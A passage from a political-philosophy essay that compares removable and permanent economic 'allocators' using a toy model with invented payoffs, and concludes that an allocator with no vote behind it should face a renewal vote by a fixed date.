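An imagined approval is also more likely to be wrong than a real one. Even the people in Weidinger and colleagues' experiments, who actually chose a principle behind a veil, sometimes dropped it once it no longer benefited them. A theorist predicting what a whole society would choose has even less evidence to rely on.

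The invented economies can include this risk. Let *m* be the chance that people turn out not to want an allocator that works. Suppose living under a permanent allocator they don't want is worth only 30, instead of the usual average of 80. They dismiss a removable one and return to the market, which is worth 50. With the same 5% chance of failure as before, the permanent allocator is worth 76 − 47.5*m* on average and the removable one 68 − 19*m*.

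| Chance that people don't want a working allocator | Removable | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, perhaps after an informed vote | 67.1 | 73.6 |
| 28% | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| 40%, perhaps after an imagined agreement | 60.4 | 57.0 |

The removable allocator does better than the permanent one only when the chance that people don't want the allocator is above about 28%. That threshold depends on made-up numbers, and it would be much higher for someone who thinks an unwanted allocator is only slightly worse than a welcome one. But the less anyone knows about what people want, the more valuable it is to be able to dismiss the allocator. So a defender who relies on an imagined agreement has more reason to accept the drawbacks of a removable allocator than a defender who has won a vote.

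A right to withdraw doesn't turn an imagined agreement into a real one. People may keep an allocator because they fear losing their income during the changeover, or because each thinks nobody else will vote to remove it. Keeping it would then be as weak a sign of consent as living under a government they can't afford to leave.

If nobody has voted for an allocator, its powers should end on a fixed date unless people vote to renew them. Those who want to keep it would then have to win support and explain its record to the landlord and the cleaner before that date. If they lost the vote, officials would need to be ready to take over the next morning.
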